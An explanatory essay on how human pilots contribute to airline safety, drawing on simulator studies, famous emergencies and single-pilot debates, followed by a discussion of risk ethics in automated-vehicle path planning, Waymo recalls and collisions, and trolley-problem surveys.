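Investigators study accidents in detail, but airlines rarely record how a pilot kept an ordinary flight out of trouble. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this to a mistake that military planners nearly made in the Second World War, when they wanted to armour bombers where returning aircraft had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that bombers hit elsewhere had not come back.

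Jon Holbrook, a NASA researcher, popularised an estimate meant to redress the balance. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), which a NASA team wrote for the magazine of a pilots' union, calls it a "thought exercise". It combines three numbers:

- Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.
- From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident.
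- Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents.

For every accident, pilots dealt with a malfunction on 0.2 × 629,000 = 125,800 flights. Since only 80% of accidents involve human error, the number for each accident that does is higher:

0.2 × 629,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000

BALPA, a British pilots' union, describes these as interventions "to keep flights safe" and says the real number is probably far higher, because the estimate counts only malfunctions, not other problems such as bad weather. That is fair, but not every intervention averts an accident. A pilot who resets an air-conditioning unit has intervened, but the flight might well have landed safely anyway. Holbrook and colleagues note that crews recover seamlessly from most malfunctions, which may mean the crews were skilful or the faults were minor.

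The estimate depends on how often the aircraft would have crashed if the pilot had not intervened. If one in 10,000 interventions prevents a crash, pilots prevent about 16 accidents for each one that involves human error. If only one in a million does, they prevent about one for every six that involve human error. Nobody has measured this share, so the estimate cannot show whether people prevent more accidents than they cause. Even an accurate count of prevented accidents would not settle whether to replace pilots, because a computer might have handled some of the same faults.

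Flight records contain traces of pilots noticing trouble early. Holbrook and colleagues describe a flight on which the crew reset the target speed in time to avoid going too fast at 1,000 feet. Pilots told the researchers that such adjustments were part of the job, not something to report.

In an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published heights and path for their arrival. The records do not include the reasons for deviations, so the other 87.6% may include both sensible detours around storms and careless flying.

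### One pilot or two

NASA and the FAA tried to measure what pilots add by comparing full crews with reduced ones. Eighteen two-person crews from five airlines flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, and the experimenters introduced six kinds of failure. For each failure, six crews had both pilots on duty. In six others, one pilot was resting when the failure began, wearing a device that blocked the sights and sounds of the flight, and could return two minutes after the alert, according to Flight Safety Foundation. In the last six runs, one pilot flew alone throughout, as if the other were incapacitated.

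In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report what happened when a generator's drive shaft broke. Several warning lights came on at once, and the crew had to find the checklist for disconnecting the drive, which prevents further damage and possibly a fire. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, describes a large hydraulic leak, which had clearer warnings.

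| | Two pilots | Second pilot resting | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive shaft: ran the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Drive shaft: ran it before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Drive shaft: lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Landed safely after both failures | All | All | All |

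The second pilot clearly saved time during the hydraulic leak. The leak had disconnected the autopilot, so a lone pilot at first had to fly by hand while finding the checklist. When the other pilot was resting, most of the delay came from the two-minute wait that the experimenters imposed.

Two pilots flying alone lost track of what their aircraft were doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other became absorbed in checklists and let the aircraft descend 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before switching on the second autopilot. Controllers had already cleared that descent, but neither the pilot nor an autopilot was actively flying for most of it.

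The evidence that two pilots diagnose faults better is weaker. Two-pilot crews did better than lone pilots at choosing the first checklist, but if crew size made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about 27% of the time. Two of the six full crews never found the right checklist. The simulator may also have caused some of the trouble with cabin pressure, since pilots in a real aircraft would have felt their ears pop.

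Kramer and colleagues conclude that one pilot is not enough on today's flight deck. During the drive shaft failure, lone pilots rated safety at 4.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable), compared with 1.75 for full crews. But Boeing designed the 737's cockpit for two people, and one of the lone pilots had to unstrap to lower the landing gear by hand. The experiment is good evidence against flying today's airliners with one pilot, but much weaker evidence about a cockpit built for one.

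A copilot may not need to be in the same room as the captain. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) summarises an experiment in which some copilots sat in a separate room with a copy of their half of the cockpit. They could talk to the captain but not see what the captain was doing. Performance and workload hardly changed, although the pilots were less certain who had done what and preferred sitting together. A real link to a copilot on the ground would add delays and could fail. Two pilots in one cockpit can also both miss a problem, as happened on Air France 447.

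### When no procedure fits

Pilots make their most distinctive contribution in emergencies that have no written procedure. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the crew with no working flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered such a failure too unlikely to plan for. The crew and an instructor who was aboard as a passenger found that they could steer roughly by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of thrust.

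The aircraft crashed while landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. Other pilots later faced the same failure in a simulator, and investigators concluded that nobody could have been trained to land safely after it. Sarter and colleagues deliberately chose accidents like this, in which crews had prevented something worse, so their cases show what pilots can do but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

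The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 improvised with the computers' help. On 15 January 2009, the A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, and took over the flying. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, tried to restart the engines. Their checklist was written for engine failure at high altitude, and they had time for only part of it. They landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, and all 155 people aboard survived.

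Starting the generator before the checklist called for it kept the flight computers powered. The aircraft therefore stayed in normal law, the control mode that prevents stalls, and Sullenberger could safely pull the stick fully back just before touchdown. The software also damped his last nose-up commands, which may have made the impact harder. The computers helped keep the gliding aircraft under control, but Sullenberger made the decision to land on the river. In *Fly by Wire* (2009), William Langewiesche gave the aircraft's design much of the credit, and Sullenberger disagreed.

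NTSB investigators tested that choice in simulators. Pilots who turned toward an airport immediately after the bird strike landed safely in 8 of 15 usable attempts. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the one attempt to return to LaGuardia failed. An airliner gliding at 100 metres per second covers 3.5 kilometres in that time and loses roughly 200 metres of height, more than a fifth of what Flight 1549 had. A computer that recognised the failure at once might have reached a runway, but if it had overestimated how far the aircraft could glide, the aircraft would have crashed into a city.

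On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an A380, burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and the fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The flight computers switched to alternate law and displayed dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure, which was far more information than the crew could use. The five pilots in the cockpit, two of whom were there to assess others, spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. When the computer prompted them to move fuel between tanks, they decided not to because they no longer trusted the damaged fuel system.

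The landing software at first gave no result for the damaged aircraft. The crew noticed that they had entered the runway as wet when it was dry. After they corrected this, the software predicted they would stop with about 100 metres of runway left. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, tested how the aircraft handled, fixed the thrust of two engines and used the third to control speed. They landed safely with 469 people aboard.

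Neither the software nor the pilots could easily have done this alone. The fly-by-wire system still steadied the aircraft, and the crew could hardly have calculated the landing distance by hand with so many systems damaged. But the software could not determine which of its own instructions to ignore. The flight also had five pilots, more than twice the usual crew, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary crew would have managed. Starliner's crew also relied on controllers on the ground to restart its thrusters.

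### The case for one pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers and airlines have a serious argument for smaller crews. Airliners in the 1950s could carry a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots, and automation has since replaced the other three. Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* reports supporters' argument that little happens in the cockpit during a long cruise. Fewer pilots would reduce costs and ease staff shortages. According to Forbes, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether flying with one pilot was feasible.

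The more modest version of the idea keeps two pilots aboard but lets one sleep while the other flies the cruise alone. Long flights now usually carry a third or fourth pilot so that people can take turns resting. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, studied this arrangement for EASA, using literature, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for several reasons:

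- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No instrument yet detects all kinds of incapacitation as reliably as a person does.
- **Sleep inertia.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, just when an emergency may require them to help.
- **Cross-checking.** One pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only when the other pilot returned.
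- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet, people typically stay alert enough to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots need one a little more than every two hours on average, while the experiments used solo periods of two and a half hours.

The conclusion is narrower than a general claim that flying with one pilot is less safe. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of their planned systems, so nobody could judge how well those systems would make up for the missing pilot. Crews in one experiment also showed no measurable effect of sleep inertia after an interrupted rest. In the engine-fire test, however, the resting pilot had woken and returned to the cockpit before the fire began, so the result does not show how a pilot copes when woken to deal with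 a fire.

The savings may also be smaller than supporters hope. Rutten and colleagues found that the arrangement would leave most of an airline's costs unchanged and add some for training and new equipment. They expected economic benefits only if regulators also let crews work longer, and found no sign of plans to allow this.

Flying an airliner with only one pilot from takeoff to landing is harder to justify. *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US records of pilots who became incapacitated in the 1980s. This happened 51 times on scheduled airlines, and the other pilot landed safely each time. It happened 32 times on charter and similar flights and led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

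If the only pilot collapses during takeoff or landing, the aircraft has almost no time to respond. Rutten and colleagues therefore reason that it would have to be able to fly and land itself, as planes with Garmin Autoland already can. The pilot would then mainly watch and wait for something unexpected, which people do badly. A ground operator could act as the second pilot, but might be just as bored, and the link to the aircraft could fail or be attacked. Having one ground operator per flight would also save little.

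Pilots' unions strongly oppose both versions. ALPA's president called flying with fewer pilots "insane". Like other unions, ALPA wants to protect jobs as well as passengers, but its safety argument depends on the evidence, which for now supports keeping two pilots.

European rules require two pilots on all airline passenger jets and on other airliners with more than nine passenger seats. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped letting single pilots fly certain business jets that it had certified for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA found falsified records and improper training. It also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar jets certified for one. This fits the view that a cockpit designed for two suits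 one pilot badly, but it does not measure the value of a second pilot, since both groups had only one.

### Machines against champions

Machines now match or beat experts in some tests of manual skill. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout race in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former world champions. The drone reached 95.8 km/h using one forward-facing camera and an onboard computer, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors.

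Much of the autonomous drones' advantage comes from reacting faster than human pilots. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports that an earlier drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three champions. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for the human pilots. At the top speed of the Abu Dhabi winner, a drone travels 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 5.9 metres in 220.

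Human pilots coped better with surprises. They could carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do, and changes in lighting affected them less. But they flew by video link, which was a handicap because, unlike airline pilots, they could not feel their aircraft move.

Research on cars has produced similar results. In *Neural network vehicle models for high-performance automated driving* (2019), Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford describe an automated car that followed a racing line at the limit of its tires' grip about as well as a champion amateur driver. Overtaking is harder because it involves other drivers. In the video game Gran Turismo, a team of cars driven by Sony's program Sophy lost to four top human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won by 104 to 52 that October. The game gave Sophy the exact positions of nearby cars, which a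 real car has to work out from its sensors.

All these races have a known course and a clear goal. Everyone on the track has agreed to race, and a drone crash means a lost race and some repairs. On Flight 1549, by contrast, the hardest part was deciding where to land, and the crew of Qantas 32 had to decide which warnings to believe. Road drivers must also judge what people who are not racing intend to do. The race results are strong evidence that machines can steer better than experts when the task is well defined, but weaker evidence about the rest of a pilot's or driver's work.

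Military AI pilots come closer to real flying. In 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, though it always had its opponent's exact position. By September 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was using AI software to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA has not disclosed who won. In 2025, the German company Helsing tested an AI pilot in a Saab Gripen fighter, with a person aboard who could take control.

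Civil regulators are also preparing for AI in airliners. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving toward separate requirements for different areas of aviation, and that developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September. An AI pilot for airliners would have to meet a much higher standard than a racing drone. To show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one accident in 629,000 flights, testers would need about 1.9 million flights, three times that number, without an accident. No flight test programme can do that before an aircraft enters service, so regulators would also have to rely on simulation, proofs about parts of the software, and long periods with pilots still aboard.

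## Everyday judgements among pedestrians and other drivers

Everyone on a racetrack has agreed to race, but a driver's choices on an ordinary street affect cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers who have not. Most drivers make these choices by habit and would not call them moral, but engineers have to build them into a driverless car's software.

### Small choices that shift risk

Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars, 20 metres ahead of a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, the car stops after about 13 metres. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 35 km/h. Passing 100 metres of parked cars at 30 km/h takes about five seconds longer, so a driver choosing a speed here trades a little time against a small chance of killing someone.

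Other choices move risk from one person to another, as when a driver decides how much room to leave a cyclist. Krügel's doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), also gives the example of braking harder, which makes a car less likely to hit the vehicle in front but more likely to be hit from behind.

### How a planner scores a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that weighs such risks explicitly. It works in a loop:

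1. It generates many possible paths for the car.
2. It estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user, and sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It scores the remaining paths by risk, comfort and progress.
4. It follows the best one for a single time step, then starts again.

The risk to a person is

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. H depends largely on how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

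Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 20 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The planner converts this into harm with an S-shaped curve:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

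Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. The last constant depends on the point of impact. The researchers deliberately left out age, sex and damage to property.

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. The table gives each person's risk in units of harm per million passes. A risk of 3 could mean ten collisions in a million passes, each with a harm of 0.3.

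| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.2 |
| Car's occupant | 1 | 2.2 |
| Total | 4 | 4.4 |
| Highest individual risk | 3 | 2.2 |

Path A minimises the total, while path B protects whoever is worst off. Compared with A, path B spares the cyclist 0.8 units but gives the occupant 1.2 more. If everyone cycled as often as they rode in cars, path A would be better for each person in the long run. But somebody who only cycles would never benefit from A, which is a good reason to consider more than the total.

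Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in one score, and a lower score is better:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk, J_E is the average difference between people's risks, J_M reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, and J_R is a discount for people responsible for the danger. The weights w set how much each principle counts. In the example, path A has an average risk of 2 and an average difference of 2, while path B has 2.2 and 0. With those two terms alone, the planner picks B unless the weight on J_E is less than a tenth of the weight on J_B.

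The worst-off term works differently from the comparison in the table because it ignores probability:

J_M = H_max^γ

H_max is the greatest harm that a collision on this path could do to anyone, and γ is at least 1. If hitting the cyclist would be equally harmful on either path, this term cannot distinguish between the paths, even though the cyclist's risk is about a third higher on path A. It also gives a crash that almost certainly won't happen the same weight as a probable one. A larger γ shrinks the term but does not fix this.

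The maximum acceptable risk can rule out a path before any scoring. If nobody may bear more than 2.5 units, the planner must reject path A unless every alternative also exceeds the limit. A limit of zero would rule out every trip, so the machine would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Who should bear more

The discount for responsibility is the most contentious part of the formula. If a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule, the planner gives that person's risk less weight, though never zero. One purpose is to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. But a child who runs into the road has also broken a rule, and Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot tell whether someone is careless or fleeing for their life. The car therefore has little basis for reducing anyone's protection.

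Their planner also gives slightly less weight to risks to people in motor vehicles, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* argues similarly that drivers voluntarily do something that threatens others. In the cyclist example, minimising total risk favours B instead of A once the occupant's risk counts for less than two-thirds of the cyclist's. The argument is stronger for an adult who chose to drive than for a child in the back seat, who no more chose to create the danger than the cyclist did.

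Carmakers have considered similar calculations. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in a paper also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe patents in which Google, and later Waymo, multiply the probability of each bad event by its severity and add up the results, including events that harm other road users. Another patent describes moving away from a lorry on one side, even if this brings the car closer to a small car on the other. These patents do not establish how the cars behave on the road.

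### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weight, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car. Compared with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk, theirs substantially reduced the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while leaving the car's own risk about the same.

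Those figures are the planner's own estimates of risk, which it is designed to reduce. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, the two planners did similar harm to people outside the car, but there were too few crashes to tell whether this planner reduces that harm.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained software to choose a target speed and position rather than score a set of paths with fixed weights. The training used recordings of real US traffic and the same estimate of harm, and it replayed dangerous moments more often because they were rare in the recordings. The software reduced risk while still driving well, but it received the pedestrians' and cyclists' true future positions with some random error added, whereas a real car has to predict those positions.

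A manoeuvre can also look safe from inside the car and dangerous from outside. Suppose an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. Its sensors have tracked the other car throughout, but the other driver has had no warning. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) estimated the risk from both positions. They ran 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the car's own risk, the risk as other road users would judge it, or the average of the two.

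The planner that used the average exposed its own car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the selfish planner did, but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At T-junctions, it often let another vehicle go first but still covered about 52 metres on average, almost exactly as far as the selfish planner. The planner that counted only the risk to other people performed worst, because it put its own car at much greater risk without consistently making others safer than the average did.

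When merging, the car took a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its movements, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a wider one. That seems sensible, but Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any models of how people predict an automated car's movements. The other simulated vehicles also kept to fixed paths and never braked to let the car in.

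### How people would divide the risk

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users by moving it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position had the lowest chance of a collision. Moving the car toward one side made a collision on that side more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They accepted a higher overall chance of a crash to make a worse crash less likely. They did much the same when told to imagine being in the self-driving car, although earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes had found that people wanted to ride in cars that protected them. They gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

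People may be less generous in a car they have paid for than when they only imagine the risk. The sample was also less representative than it first appears. In the study's preprint, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that 4,104 people took part, but only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly could complete the survey. People who found the task confusing may have different views about risk.

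Krügel's dissertation also describes an experiment with US residents, in which an empty car had to pass close to either one road worker or a group of five. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%. When the chance of hitting the group was also 1%, 90% of people chose to endanger the single worker. As the group's risk fell, fewer did so, and at 0.2% people were split roughly evenly. At that point the expected number of deaths is the same on both sides:

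5 × 0.002 = 1 × 0.01

As a group, people came close to minimising expected deaths, though not every person necessarily calculated this. Engineers can use surveys like these to learn which rules the public would accept, but not to establish that a rule is fair to a minority such as cyclists, since most respondents may rarely cycle.

### When a car may break a rule

On a narrow road, a car behind a slow cyclist can wait, squeeze past, or leave plenty of room by crossing a solid centre line. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, and the experts named 13 kinds of reason that should influence manoeuvres like this one.

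With a fifth researcher, the same team also turned three people's reasons into numbers. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, score each path from 0 to 1 for the cyclist, the driver and the policymaker responsible for the traffic rules. The car looks for a new path if any score falls below a minimum. Once the car is x metres over the line, the policymaker's score is

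R = e^(−0.2x)

This gives 0.82 at one metre and 0.67 at two. The driver's score falls the longer the car is stuck. The cyclist's score also falls if the car follows too closely, which is stressful. Waiting is therefore not always the considerate choice.

Giving everyone a minimum prevents the driver's convenience from outweighing a serious danger to the cyclist. However, somebody has to set the minimums, and on some roads no path will meet all three.

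Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on the problem with Ford, would start from the duties that drivers already owe. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that a car should obey traffic law unless it must break a rule to avoid a collision, and that it must not endanger anyone else in doing so. If a bicycle suddenly enters its lane, the car may cross a double yellow line when nothing is coming the other way. Otherwise, it must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can.

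Gerdes's rule would not let a car cross the line merely because the cyclist is slow, unless local law makes an exception. Krügel mentions a Waymo taxi that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to pass people on unicycles and scooters. The rule would allow that only if it was necessary to avoid hitting someone.

Gerdes also argues that automated cars should not speed, even when the traffic around them does. A company that programs its cars to speed has planned to break the law on every trip, and the higher speed will make any crash more severe. Obeying the limit does have a drawback, because a car doing 65 mph among cars doing 75 forces others to slow down or overtake.

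People who break a rule keep their full protection under Gerdes's proposal, whereas Geisslinger's planner would give their risk less weight. Gerdes's proposal is better for a child who runs into the road. Under it, people who follow the rules can also be sure that a car will not swerve into them to save somebody else.

The proposal is less useful when the car can meet all its duties in several ways. Gerdes reduces these duties to rules such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a reasonable speed. If both paths in the earlier example leave the cyclist a lawful gap, the rules do not determine which one the car should take. Engineers could use the duties to exclude unacceptable paths and then compare the risks of the rest.

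### Reading people

Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a glance or a wave. A driverless car's cameras may detect the wave, but the pedestrian has nobody to make eye contact with and has to judge from the car's movement whether it will stop. Slowing early and clearly is therefore one of the best signals the car can give. A car that brakes late may be just as safe by its own calculations, but leave the pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

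Yielding to everyone causes problems too. Suppose a car waits to turn across a road on which 900 vehicles pass each hour at random intervals, or q = 0.25 per second. If the car needs a gap of T seconds, its average wait is

W = (e^(qT) − qT − 1)/q

A car that accepts a six-second gap in traffic waits about 8 seconds on average, while one that requires a 12-second gap waits about 64. Frustrated drivers behind the second car may take risks, so its extra caution does not necessarily make the junction safer.

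Human drivers shorten the wait by edging forward until somebody lets them in. An automated car can do this only if its software predicts that other people will respond. If the software predicts that they will carry on, the car will find no safe gap in heavy traffic, but if it predicts too readily that they will give way, the car will force them to do so. Simulations in which nobody reacts, like those described above, cannot show how readily the software should predict that people will give way.

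### Police signals and closed lanes

Police officers and road workers can override the ordinary rules, and a car has to recognise when they do. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls over failures of this kind. Each appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

One Waymo recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, summarising Waymo's filing, says the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

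The car recognised the gesture but failed to treat it as still in force. A human driver knows that an instruction to stop applies until the officer changes it, even if a lorry passes between them. Uber's test car in Tempe made a similar mistake when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. But the officer may leave while out of view, and a car that remembered the signal and waited indefinitely would block the junction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

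The other recall concerns Waymo cars driving into closed freeway lanes. This happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and is still working on a fix. It had also recalled its cars earlier in the year for entering freeway construction zones at speed, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

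A Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first meeting one in California, but staying behind because a police car swerving with its lights on obviously didn't want anyone to overtake. Hogan had no specific rule for the situation but worked out what the police wanted.

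Scoring paths by the risk of collision can fail at closed lanes. A planner that accounts only for objects its sensors detect may rate an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest on the road, because there is nothing in it to hit. The danger is that workers may step into the lane, believing it is closed. Waymo's cars are good at avoiding people they detect, which may be why nobody was hurt, but the workers should not have to rely on that.

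### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

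Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later. That difference is plausible, and it matters because a car doing 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one doing 6 mph.

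But Waymo's comparison gives the human the same starting speed. A driver who had slowed down for the queue might have avoided the girl altogether. For the same braking distance, the impact speed depends on the starting speed as follows:

v_impact² = v_start² − 2ad

Here a is the braking rate and d is the braking distance. A car braking at the same rate from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped in the distance the Waymo car took to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. If the Waymo car had still been going 15 mph, it would probably have stopped in time. The table extends the calculation to human drivers, assuming they take one second to react and the girl appears at the same distance.

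| Driver | Speed when she appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph, according to Waymo |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph, according to Waymo's model |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | About 8 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | Stops in time |

A human driving at the 25 mph speed limit would have hit the girl before touching the brake. Waymo's car did much better than that, and probably better than an attentive driver going 17 mph. Whether it did as well as a careful driver depends on how fast such a driver would have gone past a line of cars dropping children at school. The reasons to slow down were visible before the girl was, and slowing down would not have delayed any passengers because the car was empty.

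The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also asking whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation, places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB's later account, which draws on video, describes a queue of cars. The difference could matter because a queue outside a school at drop-off time is a strong sign that children may be getting out. Investigators could compare the Waymo car's 17 mph with how fast people drive past the same queue on other school mornings.

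## Choosing whom to hit in an unavoidable crash

Once the girl appeared, the Waymo car in Santa Monica's only sensible option was to brake. Philosophers and psychologists have paid more attention to a rarer kind of crash, in which a car must hit somebody but can choose whom. They took the problem from a thought experiment about trams.

### From trolleys to cars

In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway trolley heading for five people on a track. Its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Foot thought that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody either way, so may choose the lesser harm.

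The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it permissible to pull it. Thomson also imagined someone pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Pushing him also trades one life for five, but it seems wrong. In a study cited by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, about 90% of people approved of pulling the switch and about 10% approved of pushing the man.

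The trolley problem is the problem of explaining the difference. No explanation has convinced most philosophers, and in 2008 Thomson gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

In the car version of the trolley problem, software takes the place of the bystander. A car is about to hit five pedestrians and can swerve into one instead. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair also adapt the footbridge case in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. The car cases are more complicated because the person who dies may be the car's own passenger, and because engineers have to choose the rule beforehand, as they do for ordinary traffic.

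### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

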